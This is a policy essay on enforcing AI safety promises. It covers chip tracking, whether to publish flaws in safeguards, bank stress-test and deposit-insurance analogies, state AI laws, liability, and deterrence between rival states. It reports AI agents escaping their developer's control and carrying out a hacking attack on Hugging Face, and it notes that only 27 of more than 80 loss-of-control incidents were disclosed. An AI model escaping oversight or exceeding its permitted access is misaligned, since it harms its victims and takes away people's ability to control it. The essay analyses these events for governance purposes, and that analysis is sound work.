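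New chips are easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could track chips from these few factories or, in the worst case, halt production. Inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips mainly when a state joined the agreement.

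That first search would be difficult. The research group Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific data centres, though it looked only for large data centres. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. States should be able to trace more of the chips because they have powers that Epoch AI lacks, such as ordering companies to disclose their records.

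Even so, the remaining gap could be too large for the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with a tenth as many chips could finish a banned run in 23 days, and would contain only about one in 20,000 of the chips Epoch AI counted. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but as training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with fewer operations.

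Scher and colleagues would combine satellites with supply records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. At first, they would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips rather than rely on attestation, while engineers develop better security features. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient today, but admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. They seem optimistic about finding existing chips, but their choice not to wait for perfect hardware seems sensible.

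### What the law requires and what chips can do

Governments are starting with the easier task of checking where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad. As drafted, it would accept inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options offer very different protection, because a company's statement about its own chips is useful only if the company is trustworthy.

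The act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, but it isn't yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's prospects are good.

Some of the hardware exists. The H100 has a protected area for confidential computing on the AI chip itself, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the most relevant existing product for AI governance. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking chips' identity and location. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide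 count, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date. None of this yet provides a trustworthy record of what a chip has been used for, since a chip in its permitted location may still be training a forbidden model for a customer in another country.

Chip makers have objected mainly that the technology isn't ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. The industry's doubts are more convincing for detailed records of how chips are used, since Baker and colleagues also found that those depend on unsolved research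 problems.

China objects to American control over the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued that a remote off switch would help hackers. Whether or not the H20 has back doors, China has reason to distrust a security feature that American law requires and an American company controls. It could more easily accept separate monitoring devices that both countries had designed and inspected, and that were also installed in American data centres.

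## Whether to publish the weaknesses of a safeguard

A researcher who learns how to extract the secret key from an AI chip has to decide whom to tell. If six states rely on signed reports from such chips, an accurate article about the flaw could end their agreement, even if none of them has cheated. Anyone who finds a real weakness in a safeguard that depends on belief faces the same decision, because even accurate criticism can do harm.

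### The argument for silence

The case for saying nothing has five premises:

1. The safeguard does some good.
2. That good depends on people believing in the safeguard.
3. Publishing the flaw would destroy the belief.
4. The belief will last if the critic keeps quiet.
5. Nobody would use the published information to build something better in time.

A critic who accepts all five premises should probably keep quiet, but the argument depends on every one of them. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%.

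A badly flawed safeguard may still do some good. Even if a cheat could fake every signed report, the reports might stop honest members from leaving an agreement over groundless fears of cheating. But once somebody does cheat, the same reports keep honest members in an agreement that only they are following.

A company's filters don't depend on people believing in them, so a reviewer who finds that they miss half of all dangerous questions has little reason to withhold anything except details that would help an attacker.

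Some evidence suggests that publicity alone can destroy confidence. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) describes a study of Argentina's public credit registry, which until 1998 gave lenders information only about people and firms that owed more than $200,000. When the registry announced that it would add 540,000 smaller borrowers, lenders who already had bad news about one of them cut that borrower's credit. They had learned nothing new about the borrower, but they expected other lenders to learn the bad news and lend less. A flaw that every member of an agreement privately knows about could become more damaging in the same way once it is public.

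The weakest premise in the argument for keeping a flaw secret is that belief in the safeguard will last if the critic keeps quiet. Cheats have the most reason to look for flaws, so they may already know about this one, in which case silence deceives only honest participants. Someone else may also publish it. If the chance of that is 5% each month, the chance that the flaw stays hidden is about 74% for six months, 54% for a year and 5% for five years.

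### How American and European regulators tested their banks

In two *stress tests* of banks after the 2008 financial crisis, it made a large difference whether anybody could act on bad news. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

In February 2009, American regulators announced a stress test of the country's 19 largest banks. In *Should bank stress test results be public?*, Hennessey (2009) thought the regulators should publish the results, because a panic was unlikely and better-informed markets were much more likely, but worried that naming the lowest-ranked banks might cause some to fail that were healthy enough to survive otherwise.

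The regulators published each bank's results on 7 May. Four days later, Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, that the banks could lose about another $600 billion over two years. Ten of the 19 still had to raise a total of $75 billion. They had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out, and the Treasury had promised to supply any capital they couldn't raise privately.

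Nine of the ten banks raised the money without government help, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, received $3.8 billion from a different rescue fund, so the Treasury spent nothing from the programme it had set up for the test.

Confidence rose after the results came out. Banks sold only $0.2 billion of new common shares in the first quarter of 2009, but $63 billion in the second. The yearly cost of insuring the debts of 12 of the tested banks fell from about 4.2% of the debt at the start of May to 2.5% at the start of June. The test can't explain all of the improvement, because the cost had already fallen from 6.1% in early March. The cost had been 3.3% just before regulators announced the test, so the long wait for results may have made investors more anxious.

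The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) tested 22 banks in 2009 and didn't publish the results. The following year it tested 91 banks and did publish them. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) concluded that the banking system had "rather strong resilience". Within days, many critics were calling the test too easy, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Bank Stress Tests Receive Mixed Response from Industry* (2010).

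| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks that needed more capital | 10 | 7 |
| Total shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Assumed losses over two years | 9.1% of loans | 4.4% of lending to companies, 2.1% of lending to households and small firms |
| Who would fill the gap | The Treasury, if private investors didn't | Each bank, with its own national government |

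The critics had a point, because the European test assumed much smaller losses on loans and counted losses only on government bonds that banks held for trading. It also didn't directly examine whether banks could keep borrowing.

Allied Irish Banks was among the banks that narrowly passed, according to Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed*. Four months later, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed another European test in July 2011, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it that October. Money and Banking's *An Open Letter to Randal K. Quarles* notes that doubts about the severity of Europe's tests limited their credibility at least until a tougher review in 2014.

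A wrong reassurance makes later ones less useful. Suppose investors think an examiner is equally likely to be strict, missing 10% of bad banks, or lenient, missing 80%. A clean report then lowers their estimate of the chance that a bank is bad from 10% to 4.8%. If a bank that passed turns out to be bad, their estimate of the chance that the examiner is strict drops from 50% to 11%, and a clean report on another bank lowers the chance that it is bad from 10% to only 7.4%. A good bank therefore loses about half the benefit of passing because the examiner was wrong about a different bank.

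Europe's regulators also published results for every bank, so publication alone doesn't explain the difference between the two tests. But Europe's test was too mild to find the weak banks, which had much the same effect as not disclosing them. Economic conditions also favoured the Americans, whose economy began to recover in 2009, while Europe's government debt crisis was getting worse. A stricter test wouldn't have saved the Irish banks, but it might have revealed their losses sooner.

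### Why a harder test needs a backstop

A *backstop* is an outside party or fund that fulfills a promise when whoever made it cannot or will not. *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) explains why a government that can afford a backstop is likely to run a harder test of its banks. In the model, investors can't tell strong banks from weak ones. If they suspect too many are weak, they charge all banks so much that the strong ones stop borrowing. The government can restart lending by exposing the weak banks, but depositors then run on those banks.

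Suppose 60% of banks are strong, and lending restarts only if at least 80% of the banks that pass are strong. If the test exposes a share *p* of the weak banks and never fails a strong one, the share of strong banks among those that pass is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − *p*)).

This reaches 80% when *p* is 62.5%, so the test has to fail a quarter of all banks (0.4 × 0.625). A government can publish the results safely if it can guarantee deposits at those banks. Otherwise, it must choose between runs on a quarter of its banks and a frozen loan market.

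The government with less money may even end up spending more, because if it hides which banks are weak, it may have to subsidise lending to keep credit flowing. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues point out that Europe created common financial backstops before its tougher review in 2014. That fits their theory, though regulators may also have learned from the embarrassment of the earlier tests.

On the whole, Goldstein and Sapra favour publishing the results of bank stress tests, but they warn that banks may prepare for the test instead of becoming safer. Depositors may also give a public result more weight than its accuracy justifies, as in the earlier model of public news. If regulators publish what they know, traders have less reason to investigate banks themselves, and regulators then learn less from market prices.

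Publication can also stop banks from insuring one another. Suppose there are four banks worth 1.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and each suffers extra damage if its value falls below 1. If nobody knows which banks are weak, all four can agree to share their losses, and each ends up with the average of 1.05. If a regulator names the two weak banks first, nobody will insure them. In worse times, the values might be 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The average is then only 0.9, so sharing would leave all four below 1. If the regulator names only the weakest bank, the other three can exclude it and share losses among themselves, which leaves each with 1.03. Some disclosure is therefore more useful in a crisis than in a calm period.

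Goldstein and Sapra suggest announcing the remedy together with the bad news, which suits AI much better than another of their suggestions, publishing results for the industry as a whole. Industry-wide results would reduce most of the drawbacks of disclosure, but AI has too few frontier developers for this to work well. If a reviewer announced that one unnamed company out of six had almost no protection against theft, all six would come under suspicion.

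The remedy for a flawed safeguard often won't be money. A company can repair its filters, and a regulator with the right powers can order it to. If a chip's keys are no longer safe, inspectors can visit data centres in person until engineers find a replacement. If nobody can do any of this, a reviewer who finds a serious flaw is in much the same position as a European government in 2010.

### Grading AI companies in public

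The best-known public ratings of AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. A score of 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The table compares the results with those of the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

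| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower the second time, and the average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The institute had added two indicators, so the tiny changes among the top companies aren't meaningful, but there is no sign that low grades made the industry safer. The grades didn't set off anything like a bank run either. Over the next five months the leading companies made new safety promises, though probably more because of the year's accidents than because of their grades.

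The institute can't make a company respond. Its reviewers objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. It advised Anthropic to restore its promise, but Anthropic hasn't, even though it lost trust by changing its policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative. Criticism doesn't always end cooperation, though. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report and was working inside the company by October.

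Ratings also tempt companies to improve whatever is easiest to grade. The institute lists changes that would raise each company's score with "relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

The American bank stress test suggests a partial remedy. Goldstein and Sapra attribute much of its success to regulators saying in advance what a bank needed in order to pass and what would happen if it failed. Money and Banking argues that regulators should reveal the imagined recession used in the test only afterwards, so that banks can't prepare for it. AI evaluators could publish the pass mark and the consequences of failing in advance, and keep the exact questions secret until the test is over.

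Low ratings for AI companies carry a risk that low ratings for banks don't, because a published F for one company could help a rival justify using the escape clause in its own safety policy. Reviewers can reduce this risk by stating what they don't know about the rated company's protections, but they can't remove it without withholding the grade.

Withholding results that people expect to see can also cause suspicion. In 2020 the Federal Reserve planned not to publish individual banks' results from a test of how they would cope with the pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, called the plan self-defeating because disclosure is the main point of such a test. An evaluator that has published every earlier review of a company would risk the same suspicion if it held one back.

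### False confidence and borrowed time

A safeguard that people wrongly trust can be worse than none, though people who argue for silence treat its collapse as the main danger. Suppose a company will accept a risk of a serious accident of up to 2%, and takes on projects accordingly. If it believes a safeguard prevents 80% of accidents, it will take on projects that would have a risk of up to 10% without the safeguard. If the safeguard really prevents only 20%, the risk is as high as 8%, four times what the company would have accepted with no safeguard.

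False confidence also delays repairs. In the 1980s, American savings and loan associations were paying depositors more interest than they earned on old mortgages, but their accounts still listed the mortgages at their original value. Goldstein and Sapra argue that using market prices would have revealed the problem much earlier, when it would have cost the government less to fix. Legislators who think AI companies already have the risks under control have less reason to pass a law. David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, welcomed company leaders' gestures towards a slowdown but complained that they still weren't telling people how unprepared they were.

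The best reply is that a weak norm may gain time, and critics can't count on anything better replacing it. Suppose a pledge lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 3% to 2%, and a stronger one would lower it to 1%. Publishing a flaw in the existing pledge reduces the expected risk only if it is more likely to lead to the stronger pledge than to no pledge. If the stronger pledge would lower the risk only to 1.5%, publishing must be more than twice as likely to lead to the stronger pledge as to no pledge.

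Asking a critic to wait before publishing makes sense only if the existing pledge lowers the risk, which it may not if companies take more chances because they trust it. Whoever asks must also plan to use the time to fix the safeguard, as engineers would if they expected to finish a more secure chip in six months.

Keeping a flaw secret for a short time is easiest to defend when the flaw is hard to find, nobody seems to be exploiting it, and somebody is already working on a replacement. Publication is better when people who would exploit the flaw probably know about it already, when people are taking larger risks because they trust the safeguard, or when those who could fix it won't act without public pressure. The case for publication seems to apply to most promises by AI companies, because their weaknesses are usually in the published wording, where any rival can read them.

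The chip researcher has a harder case, but can tell people privately first and set a date for publication. Software security researchers often give a manufacturer about 90 days to repair a flaw. With a chip that nobody can repair, the six states could use those days to arrange in-person inspections. The researcher should tell all six at once, because a state that heard first could cheat while the others still trusted the reports.

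## Laws, guarantees and penalties that stand behind a promise

Exposing a weak safeguard does the least harm when someone else will keep the promise if the safeguard fails. Federal insurance has protected American bank depositors in this way since the 1930s.

### Why an insured depositor stays

In Diamond's example, a depositor who withdraws early gets 1.28, and one who waits gets about 1.81 if only 25 of the 100 depositors withdraw early. If the government guarantees the 1.81, waiting pays more than withdrawing no matter what the others do, so depositors who don't need their money early have no reason to run. The bank keeps its investments, and the government pays nothing.

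The guarantee doesn't have to be certain. Let *b* be the probability that the government will pay. If everyone else runs, the bank's money reaches about 78% of the queue, and the government owes the rest 1.28 each. Joining the queue is worth 1 + 0.28*b* on average, and waiting is worth 1.81*b*. Waiting is better if

1.81*b* > 1 + 0.28*b*, which means *b* > 65%.

If depositors don't trust the guarantee enough, a panic is possible again. Deposit insurance therefore depends partly on belief, but an insurer with enough money still pays depositors if they panic.

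Federal deposit insurance began on 1 January 1934. By the FDIC's count, nine insured banks failed that year, compared with more than 9,000 banks in the previous four years. Insurance doesn't explain the whole drop, because many of the weakest banks had already closed and the government had put capital into many of the others. The comparison is cleaner at Silicon Valley Bank, where most fully insured customers stayed while the uninsured ones fled.

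### A fund that ran out and a promise nobody tested

In 1985 about 70 savings institutions in Ohio relied on the Ohio Deposit Guarantee Fund, which was privately run and had no state money behind it. That March one member, Home State Savings Bank, lost more through its dealings with a fraudulent securities firm in Florida than the fund contained. Home State's depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and then so did depositors at other members. On 15 March the governor temporarily closed all the members that were still open.

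The fund could have covered a small member's failure, but Home State's loss exceeded it. Depositors at the other members then lost their insurance too, which gave them a reason to withdraw their money even from sound institutions. If half a dozen AI companies guaranteed one another's promises, one large failure could discredit all the promises in the same way.

The European Central Bank had more success in 2012. Investors feared that Italy and Spain might leave the euro, so they charged both governments more to borrow, which made the debts harder to repay. In July the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank said it would buy the shorter-term bonds of governments that accepted a European rescue programme, with no limit fixed in advance.

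The bank never bought any bonds under the OMT programme, but Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, found that its announcements lowered two-year borrowing costs by about two percentage points in Italy and Spain and left them unchanged in Germany and France.

Britain's defence of the pound in 1992 helps explain why investors believed the ECB. Britain had to spend foreign currency, which could run out, and raise interest rates, which hurt its borrowers. The ECB would spend euros, which it can create, and its purchases would lower interest rates where they were causing the most harm. With a fixed budget, speculators would also have known how many bonds they had to sell to exhaust it. The bank also had a strong reason to act, because it would have no purpose without the euro.

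Some doubt remained about the ECB's promise to buy bonds, because the head of Germany's central bank opposed the programme and critics fought it in court until 2016. Nobody tested the promise, so outsiders could not tell whether it was a bluff. But the ECB could still have bought the bonds if investors had stopped believing the promise.

### What a guarantee costs

People who are protected from a loss have less reason to prevent it, a problem that economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose a bank has 10 of its owners' money and 90 of deposits, and pays no interest on the deposits. Safe loans return 104, which leaves the owners with 14. Risky loans return either 130 or 70 with equal probability, an average of 100. If the deposits are insured, the risky loans leave the owners with either 40 or nothing, an average of 20, so the owners choose them even though they return less on average than the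 safe loans. Half the time, the insurer has to pay depositors the missing 20.

Uninsured depositors who could see the risk would demand 110 back when the loans did well, to make up for getting only 70 when they did badly. The owners would then average only 10, so they would choose the safe loans.

In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. Explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where governments had deregulated interest rates and legal institutions were weak. This effect was stronger where coverage was generous and where the government rather than the private sector ran the insurance. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because countries with fragile banks may be more likely to introduce insurance.

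*How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) covers the years around the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, banks took more risk in countries with generous deposit insurance. During the crisis, countries with insurance had less risky banks and more stable banking systems. Overall, the harm in calm years was larger than the benefit during the crisis, but good supervision reduced that harm.

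The finding about government schemes and the collapse of Ohio's private fund fit the same explanation, although they seem to conflict. Depositors believe a government's guarantee more readily than a private one, so they watch their banks less. The ECB limited this problem by requiring governments to accept conditions before it would buy their bonds.

A backstop for AI accidents could also make people less vigilant. If a government promised to compensate everyone harmed, AI companies' customers and insurers would have less reason to ask how careful the companies were. Most proposals therefore make the company pay if it breaks its promise.

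| Instrument | Who pays | Who decides | If nobody trusts the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that enforces a company's own policy | The company | A state's attorney general, then a court | It still applies, if the state learns of the breach |
| Whistleblower protection | The company, if it retaliates | An employee, then a court | It matters more, because outsiders no longer accept official statements |
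| Liability | The company, up to what it owns | A court | It still applies, but usually after the harm |
| Bond or compulsory insurance | The company in advance, or its insurer | Whoever holds the bond, or the insurer | The money is already there |
| Standards body | Member companies | The body, under government supervision | It works if companies can't legally operate outside it |
| Threats between states | The state under attack, and perhaps the attacker | A rival state | It relies on fear, so trust isn't needed |

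### Fines for breaking a company's own policy

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make a company's safety policy legally binding. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a policy on catastrophic risk. California can sue a company for breaking its policy even if every rival has broken theirs. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency and safety policies for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

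New York's governor signed a much tougher version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, shows how much they took out:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
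| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |

While SB 53 was still a bill, California had similarly cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

Even the smallest company covered in California, with annual revenue of $500 million, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for one violation. If breaking a policy brought in $50 million and the state had an even chance of proving it, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make the breach unprofitable. A public judgment that a company broke its word might deter it more than the fine, since rivals and customers would hear of it.

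The company also writes the policy it has to follow, and can change it at any time as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. The law makes existing promises firmer, but it gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their promises vaguely.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's new regulatory office add reporting and publication requirements, and makes large developers pay the office's running costs. As in California, only the attorney general can seek penalties when a company breaks its policy, so members of the public can't sue over this under either law.

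These laws also depend on someone being willing to accuse a company. In September, the Midas Project, which had no power to make the state act, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, and might have broken SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting. Legislators had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which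 it had earlier opposed. The company may have changed its mind about the danger. It may also have seen that the public would hold it to a higher standard anyway, in which case a stricter law would mostly constrain its rivals.

### Employees who report a breach

A state can't punish a breach it never hears about, and employees are often the only people who know of it. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give monthly updates to those who do.

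The rules of evidence favour the employee. A fired employee only has to show that their reporting probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, to a much higher standard, that it would have fired them anyway.

The main weakness of the special protection is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from it. An engineer in another role who noticed a secret training run might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

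In the earlier example, 20 people each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, so the chance that at least one would report it was 18%. Suppose five of them work on risk. If legal protection raises the individual chance to 5% for those five alone, the chance of at least one report rises to 33%. If it does so for all 20, the chance rises to 64%.

Protecting employees who report problems helps most when outsiders have stopped believing official statements, because the reports give them other evidence. It doesn't help much if that evidence is too technical for the attorney general's staff to assess. New York removed all special protection for these employees from its law, which seems a poor choice because the law depends so much on companies' accounts of themselves.

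### Suing after an accident

Courts can also make a company pay under older laws that don't mention AI. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, using its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had escaped.

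According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company also pointed to its published technical report and the independent investigation it had commissioned.

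The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. California's courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person misled, and for a million people the total would be $5 billion. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and an order to stop the practices. That order could matter more than the money, because OpenAI would have to follow it whatever its rivals did.

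Liability can't make a company pay more than it owns, and this limit is particularly serious for AI. Suppose a company worth $200 billion faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion a year. The threat of lawsuits gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. A severe enough accident might also leave no working court to hear the case.

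Compulsory insurance would make AI companies pay some of the cost in advance. Insurers would charge yearly premiums, could inspect companies and might refuse to cover reckless ones. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. If they charged every company the same, careful companies would subsidise careless ones, and moral hazard would return.

American nuclear insurance is a partial model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments require reactor operators to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors. The law also limits the total they pay. If six AI companies contributed $20 billion each, their pool would hold $120 billion, or 6% of the damage in the example above. Governments would have to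 cover the rest or leave it uncompensated.

A bond would suit smaller promises that are easier to check, such as completing an audit by a certain date. The company would deposit money with an outside party and lose it if it broke the promise. In the earlier example, where a breach brings in $50 million and the state has an even chance of proving it, a bond of more than $100 million would deter the company, while a $1 million fine would not. The deposit should be in cash or government debt. A bond in the company's own shares would be circular backing, since the shares might collapse on news of the breach.

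### A standards body that companies couldn't leave

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

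FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American securities brokers. Its member firms fund it, and the SEC supervises it. It can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to belong. Expulsion from a voluntary association of AI companies would be no penalty once the other members were leaving too. An AI standards body would need a similar law that barred companies from selling their models if they left.

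Self-regulation can fail even with such a law. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his enormous fraud. An AI body would also depend heavily on each member. FINRA has thousands of member firms and could lose one with little harm, but if six developers shared an AI body's costs equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget. Nobody would believe that the body would punish its largest members unless the SEC or another agency could overrule it.

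Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. Bogen wants rules that make companies fix what testers find, and ways to tell outsiders about failed safety checks. Elon Musk suggested that companies test each other's models, including those of leading Chinese developers. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find flaws, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

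### Bills in Congress

Only legislation can compel participants, and Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate's commerce committee, objected.

Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The bill would go further than SB 53 and the RAISE Act because the board, rather than the company, would write the standards.

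Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said he was working on a catastrophic risk bill with senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. His worry is reasonable, since a board that can hold back a model could favour one company over another. Courts could review the board's decisions without leaving companies to set their own standards.

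When asked that day why anyone should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." That answer relies almost entirely on belief. The signatories did at least write that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal to require embedded evaluators at frontier developers. For national security reasons, Senator Josh Hawley wants to make testing compulsory before release. In November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A company that asks for a law that would bind it gives some evidence that it would accept restraint if its rivals had to, though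 it risks little by supporting a bill that may never pass.

Congress could also weaken the existing legal backing by overriding state AI laws, as the White House has urged. SB 53 doesn't apply where it conflicts with federal law, so a company planning two years ahead can't be sure that California will still be able to punish a breach. This wouldn't matter if a federal law imposed stronger duties instead, but if it set only voluntary standards, companies' promises would again depend on belief.

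### Threats between rival states

No court can fine the United States or China for breaking an AI agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to gain decisive control through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this situation.

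MAIM doesn't require goodwill between states, and a state that completely distrusts its rivals may fear them all the more. But the threat has to be believable and clear, and critics doubt that it is either. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, questions whether the threat would produce stable deterrence.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a state would lose 100 if its rival achieved dominance, and that it puts the chance of this at *d*. An air strike with an even chance of stopping the rival's project would reduce the expected loss by 50*d*. If the risk of war adds an expected loss of 20, the state will strike only if *d* is above 40%, and by then the rival may be close to succeeding. A covert cyberattack might work only one time in five, reducing the expected loss by 20*d*, but it might add an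 expected loss of only 2, so the state would attempt it once *d* passed 10%.

Sabotage is therefore the more believable threat, because the attacker loses less by carrying it out. But it works poorly as a warning, since engineers may mistake it for an ordinary fault, and then their government won't learn that it has crossed a line.

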